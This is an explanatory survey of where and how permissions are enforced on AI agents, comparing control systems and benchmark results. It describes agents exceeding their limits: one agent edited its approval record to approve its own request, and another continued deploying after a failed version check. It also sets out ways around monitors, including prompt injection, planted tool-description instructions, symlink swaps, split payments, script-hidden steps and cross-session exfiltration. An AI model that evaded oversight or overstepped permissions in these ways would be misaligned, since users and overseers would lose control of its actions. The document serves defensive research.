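A grant has no effect unless software checks an action against it while the action can still be stopped. Security engineers call the place where this check happens an enforcement point. At least six enforcement points lie between the assistant's decision to email Alice and the message's arrival, and different information is available at each.

| Enforcement point | What the check can use | What it can miss | Main cost |
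|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the model | The whole conversation | Any case where the model overlooks or ignores the rule | Possibly worse work |
| Proxy in front of tool calls | The tool's name, Alice's address, the attachment's file name | What the tool does next, and mail sent another way | A rule for every tool |
| The application's screen | The button the assistant is about to press | Effects that the screen doesn't show | An accurate model of each application |
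| The browser's network requests | The request that sends the message | Traffic in formats the check can't read | A list of each site's requests and their meanings |
| The operating system | Accounts, files, programs and connections | Whether a permitted connection carries the right message | Setup, and software that stops working |
| The mail service | The final recipients and attachment | Whether the review took place | The provider's cooperation |

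### A written instruction

The employee could tell the assistant, "Email the report only to Alice, and only after the review." The model may apply this instruction sensibly to cases nobody foresaw, such as an automatic reply that names a colleague of Alice's. But Christodorescu and colleagues note that even training gives only a statistical guarantee, and a sentence in the prompt can hardly give a stronger one.

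Software teams often put such instructions in a rules file that coding agents read at the start of a task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a model-free filter that blocks forbidden requests to a mock service. Three coding agents, with their permission prompts switched off, faced temptations such as a destructive shortcut and an access token left in the project.

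Agents behind the gate tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked them all. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs when there was no gate and a neutral file replaced the rules file, although the service rejected three of them.

The comparison is flawed because a script error put the gate in front of the service both in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file, so nobody knows how often the rules alone would have worked. The attempts were also too rare to show whether the file changed what the agents tried to do.

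The file did lower Codex's score on hidden tests of its code, from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the scores of the three other agents tested moved by less than 2.5 points. On these tasks, a rule calling for idempotency keys conflicted with a rule to do exactly what the task asked, and Codex added the keys.

### Checking the tool call

A proxy receives each tool call before the tool does. If the assistant calls an email tool, ordinary code can compare the recipient with Alice's address and block the call if they differ. Progent applies its rules at this point.

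The check covers only calls that pass through it. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), three coding agents attach their file checks to individual tools rather than to the agent's whole process. Gemini CLI checks the path in its file tool's code, Codex uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user. A shell command bypasses all three. An assistant with a command line could likewise send mail through another program without calling the email tool.

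*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves the decision into an operating-system service called CSAgent. Before each tool call, shell command or action on the screen, the software running the agent calls CSAgent to check whether the action fits the user's intent and the current circumstances. For example, CSAgent might check the file's path when the user has named a file to delete, and check that a backup exists when the agent is deleting files during a clean-up. Developers prepare these rules before the agent runs, so the service doesn't have to generate a policy for every task.

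On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.18% to 1.97%. The headline figure of more than 99.36% of attacks blocked is slightly high because it is a geometric mean over three benchmarks. An ordinary average of the same results is about 98.9%. Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks for two of the benchmarks themselves, by pairing users' requests with actions that didn't match them.

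The average delay was 6.83%, but on AgentDojo it was 48.46%. Agents under attack completed 35.48% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.75%. Many of those tasks depend on email or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted, so it stopped the agent and asked for confirmation. The supplier report could be interrupted in the same way if the company treats text written by suppliers as untrusted.

CSAgent also relies on the agent's software to request permission from the service before acting. Gong and colleagues assume that this software is trustworthy even when the model isn't. An attacker who took control of the software could skip this request.

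### Buttons and web pages

When the assistant sends an email through a webmail page, its last action is a click on "Send". On Android, CSAgent can interpret some clicks by finding the screen element at the chosen coordinates and looking up the function that pressing it runs. This requires analyzing the application's source code beforehand, and an outside company may not have that code. According to Zhou and Zhang, VeriSafe Agent checks the screen state that an action should produce against logical rules.

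In AC4A, an application's developers label the elements of each web page with the resources they expose. These labels make it possible to limit what an agent reads as well as what it presses. The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that an agent with unrestricted access to the screen can capture private messages and notifications unrelated to its task.

Sharma and Grossman assume that these labels are correct. If a mail application labelled its "Send" button as requiring only permission to save a draft, AC4A would let an assistant with that permission send the email. Information can still leak when the labels are correct. For example, someone with access to only this week's calendar may see that a meeting repeats weekly and work out part of next week's schedule.

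### The request behind the click

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the browser's network requests instead of its clicks. In an early experiment, an agent that was blocked from navigating directly to Hacker News searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. There are too many routes to a page to list them all, but a purchase or a deletion normally has to reach the website as a recognisable request.

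ceLLMate needs an "agent sitemap", in which the site's developers say what each important request does. One entry might identify the request that places an order and show where to find the total price. A policy can then allow an order under $50, and a counter can stop the agent from placing two $49 orders. To protect the supplier report, the webmail provider would have to identify the request that sends a message and the part of it that contains the recipients.

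The main security test of ceLLMate used 12 scripts to emulate an agent that an attacker already controlled. The policy allowed the agent to read and comment on issues in GitLab, and the scripts tried to do other things, such as deleting projects or adding the attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policy plainly excluded, so the result shows that the filter works but is little evidence of how it would handle subtler attacks.

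In a separate speed test, ceLLMate made 11 page visits take 7.25% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15.0% longer with 300. Waiting for a model usually takes much longer, so a user might not notice the delay.

ceLLMate doesn't cover WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. It also doesn't judge the content of a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment could put a secret in its comment.

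### Accounts and processes

The operating system can limit an agent no matter which tool the agent uses. The separate agent accounts in the Windows preview work at this level. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes that such an account have no administrator rights, limited computing resources and a network proxy that permits only listed destinations.

Coding agents on macOS usually rely on process confinement. Their sandboxes use Seatbelt, an Apple mechanism that restricts what a running program can do without running it under a separate user account. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) notes that Apple has deprecated the interface that starts these sandboxes, though products still depend on it. The sandboxes typically restrict only the commands an agent runs, not the agent's own process.

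These controls could stop the assistant from opening other company files or contacting unknown servers. They are much less useful for checking the email itself, because a message to Alice and one to a stranger may travel over the same permitted connection to the mail server. If the employee wants only a draft, it is safer not to give the assistant any way to send mail.

Tool servers also need limits, because a local MCP server often runs with all the user's rights, even if it only looks up the weather. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each server in a container with its own files and network rules. A manifest lists what the server may use, and the container blocks the rest.

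In one test of AgentBound, a malicious server tried to steal a private login key. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. When it also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key. Across 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped all the attacks involving eight servers and some of those involving a ninth.

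The remaining attacks stayed within the servers' permissions or did not involve system resources. The description of one server that reported the time contained a hidden instruction telling the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another tool. The server itself did nothing its manifest forbade. A malicious tool could try to redirect the supplier report in the same way, and only a check on the email's recipient would catch it.

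The container added less than a millisecond to ordinary operations and up to roughly 400 milliseconds to server startup. This small delay is worth accepting for protection against file theft, particularly since the servers need no changes.

### The file checked and the file used

A permission normally refers to a file by name, but the name can lead to a different file by the time the software opens it. Suppose `config.txt` is a link to `.env`, a file of passwords. A rule that protects only the name `.env` would let an agent read the passwords through `config.txt`. Security engineers have known about such gaps for decades, but an agent can create the links itself.

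Commey's system requires that the file used be the same file that was checked. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a separate program that decides whether to allow each request. The broker follows any links to the actual file, checks that file, and confirms that it is still the same file when opening it. Programs the broker starts run under the same file rules or stricter ones.

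Commey tested it with 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| A list of allowed tools, paths and sites | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 |
| The broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| The broker and the agent's sandbox | 2 |

The difference between the last two rows comes from ten attacks in which the agent's process bypassed the broker. In one, the process edited the record of approvals to approve its own request. The two attacks that defeated the full system disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted site. The system held another 14 attacks for a person to review, so its protection depends partly on that person's decisions.

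Eight attacks each left a file that a program outside the sandbox would run later, such as a task that a code editor starts when someone opens the folder. All eight defeated the ordinary command sandbox. Limiting an agent to one folder offers little protection if another program trusts everything in that folder.

The broker took 4.0 milliseconds to handle a request that did no work, and starting another program took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual. The loss of function matters more than these delays. The system completed 43 of 46 individual operations but only four of seven workflows, because it forbids some things developers do routinely, such as running a build that starts other programs.

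Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, and approximated commercial sandboxes instead of testing the products. The weakness is still real, because ten of the attacks reproduce publicly disclosed incidents. It is also easy to reintroduce, since Commey found eight flaws in the new system during development, seven of them gaps between a name and the thing it referred to.

One of those flaws let an agent use an approval for a different file. A reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link called `cert.txt`. The agent then pointed the link at the password file, and the approval still worked. Commey fixed this by tying each approval to the actual file. For the supplier report, the software should record a fingerprint of the version that the reviewing agent approved and compare it with the attachment just before sending, rather than only checking that the attachment is called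 `supplier-report`.

### What the mail service is told

The mail service receives the final address list and attachment, and it can count messages even if the assistant restarts. It is also the last place to stop the email. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted.

But the service can enforce only the limits it receives. As described earlier, a limited grant can be turned into a token that permits sending any mail, including a message to Bob with the full supplier records attached.

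Zhou and Zhang express the condition for avoiding this as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives every effect those controls allow, α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Every effect the controls allow must be one the policy permits. The mail token fails this requirement because it allows delivery to Bob, which the policy does not permit. Controls may be stricter than the policy, but they could then block useful work.

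Software can check this condition automatically only if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a sufficiently simple logical language, any uncertainty about which resource a call reaches counts against allowing the call, and the agent cannot bypass the controls.

To make such checks possible, Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts. A contract would state which resources a tool can access, what data it can send, who can receive the data and what it can change elsewhere. An email tool's contract would have to mention any copy that the tool automatically sends to an outside archive. If a later version of the tool also forwarded attachments to another service, its name and inputs might stay the same, but its contract would change, and the software would have to compare the new contract with the grant. The proposal still depends on somebody describing the tool accurately.

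### Measuring what the checks leave open

Most security tests count how many attacks succeed. A defence can do well on them because the agent never proposed the dangerous call, even if the defence would have allowed it. *Ajar* measures the access that a defence leaves open by checking whether it would allow calls that the agent didn't make.

One task asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent. The correct call changes scheduled payment 7 to the new amount. A planted instruction asks for a call to the same tool that would redirect payment 6 to an attacker. The study presents both calls to the defence, along with calls the task doesn't need, such as checking the account balance. The study generated 3,551 distinct calls across 97 AgentDojo tasks.

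The main score is called leakage:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls offered

The study gives an unneeded call a weight of 1 if it only reads or drafts something of the user's own, and 27 if it irreversibly affects money or another person. It also measures how many necessary calls get through.

The table shows results when Claude Sonnet 5 makes the defences' decisions. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would allow a call, and CaMeL tracks where data came from. The last two rows are reference points built from the tasks' known solutions.

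| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Change in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90.2% | None |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | Not measured | −3.4 points |
| Correct tools, any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | Not measured |
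| Correct tools and arguments | 0.002 | 91% | Not measured |

Auto mode left much more open than the other four defences, though the study could score it only on calls its agent agreed to issue. The order of the other four is uncertain because their plausible ranges overlap. AC4A's leakage varied from 0.096 to 0.136 across three identical runs. The labels are also partly a matter of judgement, since AgentDojo's tests confirm only 27% of them.

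Leakage was almost the same with AC4A and Progent, but agents completed 50.5% of harmless tasks with AC4A and 87.6% with Progent, so leakage should be measured alongside task completion. The difference probably came mainly from the permissions rather than from AC4A's checking code. In this study, a model wrote the permissions once, before each task began, and AC4A enforced them exactly, even when they were too broad or left out something the task needed.

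## When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

*Ajar* scores defences on single calls, and most permission systems also decide on single calls. An agent can pass every such check and still produce a result that nobody allowed. Let ok(a) be true when a check allows action a on its own, and let F be the set of action sequences that the company forbids. The trouble comes from sequences for which

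ok(a₁) ∧ ok(a₂) ∧ … ∧ ok(aₙ), and yet (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ∈ F

Here are three cases from an office:

- **Salaries.** The assistant may read the salary file and may post on the company's intranet. It reads the file and posts a summary of average pay by team. One team has only one member.
- **Payments.** The assistant may pay up to $500 at a time without approval. It settles a $5,400 bill in twelve payments of $450.
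- **Invoices.** The assistant may raise invoices and may approve them. It raises one and then approves it.

A stricter check on single calls can prevent these combinations only by banning one of the steps, which would also stop the assistant from approving a colleague's invoice. The software has to record between calls whether the assistant has opened the salary file, how much it has already paid, or who raised the invoice.

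### Old answers from finance and accounting

Financial firms faced a version of the salary problem long before agents existed. A consultant who has seen one bank's confidential plans should not then advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash formalized this custom in 1989 as the Chinese Wall model, which groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant may at first open any company's files, but after that cannot open the files of other companies in the same class.

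*The Chinese Wall Policy*, a set of lecture slides, gives the policy's two rules. A consultant may read a file if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a conflict class in which they have opened no files. They may write to a file only if the read rule lets them read it and they can't read any unsanitised file from another company. Without the write rule, a consultant could copy Bank A's plans into an oil company's file, where a colleague who advises Bank B might read them.

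In the salary case, the write rule would stop the assistant from posting on the intranet once it had opened the salary file. It could also stop updates to the holiday calendar. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that the original model lets a subject write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version adds new walls as information spreads. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, enforces the policy with an ordered set of labels, which is closer to the methods that attach labels to the data itself.

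The read rule doesn't suit the supplier report. The suppliers compete with each other, so the assistant would have to stop after reading the first supplier's records, even though the report's purpose may be to compare them.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 model deals with fraud and error instead of secrecy. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes it as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. In a well-formed transaction, users change important data only through programs certified to keep that data consistent. For example, a payment program always subtracts from one account the same amount it adds to another. A company could give the assistant a tool for paying approved invoices rather than direct access to the accounts. If the tool also keeps a running total, it can refuse any payment that would exceed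 the limit.

Separation of duties addresses the invoice case. *Commercial Security* states the principle that no single person may carry out a sequence of functions that ends in undetected fraud. For instance, whoever enters new stock into the system should not also check stock out. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) bases a mechanism for enforcing this on the controls in paper systems, and Thomas and Sandhu later did the same.

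The principle works because two people are less likely than one to commit the same fraud or make the same mistake. Two agents may not be as independent. If they run on the same model and read the same planted instruction, both may follow it. If the assistant writes the reviewing agent's instructions, it has much influence over the approval of its own work. For payments, it seems safer for the approval to come from a person, or at least from an agent that the assistant doesn't instruct.

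### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider worked out what software can enforce by watching a program run. His monitor is a security automaton, which tracks the program's steps by moving between states. If the current state has no move for the next step, the monitor halts the program before it takes that step.

One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The rule needs only two states, "nothing read" and "file read", and it allows sending only in the first. It would cover the salary case, and Waghmare and Sufi's session guard works in much the same way.

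Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite step, after which no later step can undo the violation. "Every approved invoice gets paid eventually" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice may still be paid however long it has waited. A deadline would let the monitor detect a late payment, but halting the assistant wouldn't get the invoice paid.

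The monitor also can't enforce rules that depend on comparing different runs, because it has access to only one. Whether the intranet post reveals anything about salaries depends on whether different salaries would have changed what the assistant wrote. The company therefore has to use a stricter rule, such as no posts after opening the salary file, even though this also blocks a post about the canteen.

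The invoice rule is a safety property, and a small state machine can enforce it. Each invoice has its own state machine, which records everyone who has written any part of it.

| State of the invoice | Request | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| None | p raises it | Moves it to Raised and lists p as an author |
| Raised | r changes it | Leaves it in Raised and adds r to the authors |
| Raised | q approves it | Moves it to Approved if q is not an author; otherwise refuses |
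| Approved | r changes it | Returns it to Raised and adds r to the authors |
| Approved | Someone pays it | Moves it to Paid |
| Any | Anything else | Refuses |

Suppose the assistant raises an invoice for $900 and then tries to approve it. The monitor refuses because the assistant is one of the invoice's authors, so the employee approves it instead. If the assistant then changes the amount to $9,000, the invoice goes back to Raised, and nobody can pay it until someone other than an author approves the new amount. Without this reset, the assistant could get a small invoice approved and then increase the amount.

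This machine can't stop the assistant from splitting one bill into twelve invoices. That takes another machine for each supplier, whose state is the total paid so far this month and which allows a payment p only if

total + p ≤ limit

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) applies Schneider's model to agents. A monitor checks every request before the request changes anything and records its decision in a tamper-evident log. *Maris* (2025) adds time limits for groups of agents, so a rule can require that an earlier step happened within the past hour. When an agent posts a message to a group, Maris checks the message separately for each recipient.

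### Predicting whether a right can leak

A monitor only has to decide whether the next step breaks a rule. Before the task starts, an administrator may want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give the assistant the right to approve its own invoices, which is harder to determine. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can answer every question of this kind.

"Protection in Operating Systems" adds commands to the access matrix that can change it. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it.

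In their proof, the matrix imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells represent the symbols on the machine's tape, new rows and columns provide more tape, and each command performs one step of the computation. The commands insert the right in question only if the machine halts. A program that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any computation will halt, which Turing had proved impossible.

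The question becomes decidable if nobody can create new users, programs or files. The matrix then has a finite number of possible states, and a program can search them all, though this may take too long to be practical. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one elementary change, but such a system can't create a file and make its creator the owner in a single command, which most real systems need to do.

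A more practical rule for agents is that permissions can shrink during a task but never grow, as in Progent between approvals. The assistant then never gains a right outside its original grant, so the administrator only has to read that grant. This rule doesn't prevent the three office cases, because in each the assistant had all the rights it needed from the start.

### Paths and dependencies

Several recent systems check combinations of steps while an agent works. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which builds a graph of the run. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. A rule specifies a forbidden path and the labels of the nodes on it. One rule blocks the email tool if a path leads to it from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal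 data, even if the path runs through several agents. A similar rule for the intranet would cover the salary case.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it raised only two false alarms. In both, an agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after looking something up on Wikipedia, which SEAgent had labelled as unverified.

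These results depend on the labels, which a language model proposed and people then corrected. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers. Its rules can match labels and the arguments of a call but can't add up amounts, so they can't express the payments limit.

In Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the graph consists of events, such as messages, tool calls and results. Each event has links to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Their system, FORGE, checks this graph against rules in Datalog, a language from database research. The core of the invoice rule could look like this:

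`Deny(a) :- Approves(a, p, i), Raised(p, i).`

The software denies an action if a principal is using it to approve an invoice that the same principal raised. Rules can also build on their own results. For example, if a rule marks an event as secret whenever it depends on a secret event, every event that depends on the salaries is marked secret, however many steps lie between them. Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always produces a decision. This is consistent with the undecidability result because FORGE checks one proposed action against the events so far and doesn't predict all possible futures.

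One test of FORGE used a group of agents that look up US drug labels. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before each session of lookups. Agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. Every run produced the correct answer, with or without FORGE. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

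The rules even raised the average success rate of agents handling customer service for an airline, from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something, so the agents evidently used the refusals to correct themselves. On AgentDojo, agents that already had the user's request repeated to them fell for 14.1% of attacks. Adding FORGE's rules about where each action's details came from cut this to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

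### Order and forbidden combinations

Some tasks require a particular order of steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, write such a rule as prec(A, B), which means that A may happen only after B. Both parts can refer to the same item. For the supplier report, a simplified version would be:

prec(send version x, sign off version x)

Sharing x matters because an agent may validate the wrong thing. In one recorded run, an agent estimated how a car's camera had moved, used the estimate to mark moving objects in a video, and then validated the finished output. The rule required the agent to validate the estimate before using it. Each call looked fine on its own, and the run did contain a validation.

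VIGIL caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless ones. Progent, which checks calls one at a time, caught 40 and raised 47 false alarms. A language model that read the whole run caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL's detection rate is probably lower in everyday use, because Li and colleagues left out runs whose records didn't clearly show whether the agent had broken a rule.

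A language model translates the written rules into VIGIL's notation, and it can get them wrong. In one case it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single event.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one violation, the skill's instructions for Databricks, a data platform, required the agent to stop if the platform's command-line program was missing or out of date. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent continued with the deployment commands.

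*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves a guarantee about combinations of steps. The software assigns each tool a type of action, such as reading or sending outside, and records the types the agent uses in a session. An administrator lists pairs of types that must not occur together, and the software refuses any action that would complete a pair.

The theorem applies when every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types. If the list contains such a pair for each outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the agent would have to complete a listed pair. When the agent requests the later action in a pair, the software refuses because the earlier one is already on record.

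This guarantee holds only if the list is complete and does not change during the session. The software must also check and record each request before checking the next. Otherwise, if one agent requests to read a confidential file while another requests to send a message, the software could check both requests before recording either, and so allow both.

A complete list of forbidden pairs is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. With the full list, none of 544 data-stealing attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded, but 39.9% did when Muruaga removed a single pair. An attack can also avoid the listed pairs by using more steps, such as reading a document, copying it to a file and then sending it through an internal channel. Muruaga therefore also forbids certain sequences of three or more steps.

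For the supplier report, the assistant needs to read confidential records and email someone outside, the combination an administrator would be most likely to forbid. Muruaga allows an exception if the user declares before the session that the task requires both. The ban on combining them then no longer protects the records, so other checks must ensure that the email goes to Alice with the right attachment.

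The software also sets budgets, and in one test it blocked a third transfer when the limit was two. This covers only part of the payments case, because the checks apply to types of action and not to the details of each call, so they don't limit the size of the first two transfers.

AgentDojo is a poor test of how well software handles combinations of permitted steps. In Muruaga's comparison, Progent with handwritten rules and Muruaga's own system both stopped all the AgentDojo attacks, and agents completed about as many tasks with either one. Li and colleagues found that most violations in AgentDojo show up in a single call. The 72 rule-breaking runs in VIGIL's main test are better evidence that remembering earlier steps helps.

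### Steps outside the monitor's view

Zhou and Zhang note that checks across several calls work only if the monitor observes those calls. An assistant could write a short script that reads the salary file and posts the summary. A monitor of tool calls would then record one command instead of a separate read and post.

VIGIL missed a violation for this reason. An agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which put a file into an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The rule required an integrity check before the deletion, but the archiving and the deletion both happened inside the script. A sandbox that reports the files a script opens and the connections it makes could reveal some of these steps.

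FORGE likewise can't check network connections that an agent's code opens without using the tools and web libraries FORGE monitors. In the AgentDojo test, it also didn't check the agent's final reply to the user. The few attacks that still had an effect worked through that reply.

SEAgent clears its graph and the agent's context after each exchange with the user. A language model then selects which earlier entries to bring back, and SEAgent restores their links in the graph. A file can survive this reset, so if the assistant saves the salaries in a notes file and opens it the next day, the new graph may show only that the assistant read a file. Muruaga's history also ends with the session, and a test attack that read data in one session and sent it in the next got through. A longer history would close this gap but block more harmless work, since an assistant that once opened the salary file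 might never be able to post again.

Companies may not be able to apply such rules to the logs they already keep. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through a monitor for rules about past events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. To apply the invoice rule, the log would need to identify the invoice, who wrote it, who approved it and which version they approved.

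The monitor also has to get these facts from a source the agent and outsiders can't alter. In the same study, a single planted line caused a simple check of where text came from to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The study closed this gap by linking each result to the tool call that produced it, instead of trusting claims in the text about its origin.

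## Following data from one step to the next

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data instead of to the sequence of steps. Each piece of data carries labels, and software copies those labels onto anything the agent makes from it. Before the agent sends anything, a check compares its labels with the destination. An agent that has opened a salary file can therefore still post about the canteen on the intranet, as long as nothing from the file went into the post. A monitor that bans all intranet posts after the agent opens the file would block that post.

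### Secrecy labels and trust labels

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the military's handling of classified documents into rules for computers. A program may not read data above its own security level, and it may not write to anything below that level. The second rule stops a program with access to secret files from copying one into a public folder. A few years later, Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect data from corruption. Under Biba's model, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change data that is more trustworthy.

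An agent needs both kinds of protection. Bell and LaPadula's rules would let the assistant read a malicious web page, because the page is public. Biba's rules would forbid that, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from publishing the supplier records.

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave such rules a general form. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If an agent makes z from x and y, then

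label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this rule to agents. "Confidential" is stricter than "public", and "untrusted" is stricter than "trusted". Suppose one confidential record and one web page go into the supplier report:

| | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | Confidential | Trusted |
| Web page | Public | Untrusted |
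| Report | Confidential | Untrusted |

The report is more restricted than either source, because it takes the stricter label in each column.

A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, in which case the join keeps only the readers that both lists share:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the employee, the reviewing agent and Alice may read the record, and anyone may read the web page, then those three may read the report. If the assistant adds a second record that Alice may not read, she may no longer read the report.

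Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks on a tool call. The first requires a trusted decision for any action with consequences, and the second allows data to go only to its permitted readers. The first check can apply to the choice of recipient but not to the attachment, so the assistant may email Alice a report containing text from the web if the web page didn't influence the decision to email her. A false price from the page could still reach her, because a trust label records where text came from, not whether it is true.

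### CaMeL plans before it reads

An ordinary agent reads the web page and chooses its next action in the same conversation, so every later decision is also labeled "untrusted". CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates reading from choosing actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a planner model that receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task, and a quarantined model that processes the untrusted text and has no tools. In its account, an interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.

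For the supplier report, the program could look like this:

```
records = read_records(status="approved")
draft = quarantined_model("Write a price report", records)
review = reviewing_agent("Check the figures", draft)
if review == "approved":
    send_email(to=alice, attachment=draft)
```

The planner writes all of this before anyone opens a record. An instruction in a record to send Bob a copy has no effect, because the program contains no step that writes to Bob. Planted text can still falsify the draft or mislead the reviewing agent, and so affect whether the email goes out.

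Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help if the recipient's address comes from untrusted data. If the user asks the assistant to write to the address in some meeting notes, an attacker can change that address without changing the program. CaMeL therefore checks a policy before each tool call and can block a call that would send confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that ordinary security software can also analyse a plan written as a program, provided that the tools the plan calls have clear meanings.

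*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. A newer test suggests that CaMeL completes considerably fewer tasks when its policy checks are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 32 of the 48 harmless runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. One attack succeeded in 240 scored runs without the checks, and none in 231 with them, so the separate planner evidently stopped most of these attacks by itself. The sample is small, though, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

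### Fides hides data as it goes

Like Conseca, CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on something the agent has not yet read, such as "do everything due today on my to-do list".

Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, keeps the usual loop in which the model picks one action at a time. The conversation has its own label. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model to summarise it. It can also read the variable's contents, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label.

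In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks off, and none against Fides with the checks on. The labels were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

In newer results from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Fides with GPT-5 completed 57.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks without human approval, and 78.9% when a person could approve the actions that its checks had stopped.

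### Labels that only rise

A join is never less strict than its inputs. As an agent reads more, its conversation tends to become untrusted, confidential and open to very few readers, until hardly any action passes the checks. An ordinary GPT-4o agent with no checks completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. When Costa and colleagues gave its whole conversation one label and enforced the policies, it completed 20.0%. Hiding much of the untrusted data in variables let Fides complete 47.6% under the same policies.

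Summarising a long history makes this worse. Shah and Kathrotia note that a single untrusted message can cause an entire summary to be marked as untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or recording the source of each claim.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish two ways to relax a label's restrictions when necessary. Declassification permits the release of restricted data, as when a manager clears an internal record for Alice. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, as when the employee reads a supplier's delivery instructions and tells the assistant to follow them.

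Software can apply limited versions of both automatically. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data to someone who isn't on the data's list of readers if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, assuming that the user intended it. This works against planted instructions but not against overeager agents, since an assistant that attached a confidential file on its own initiative would pass the check.

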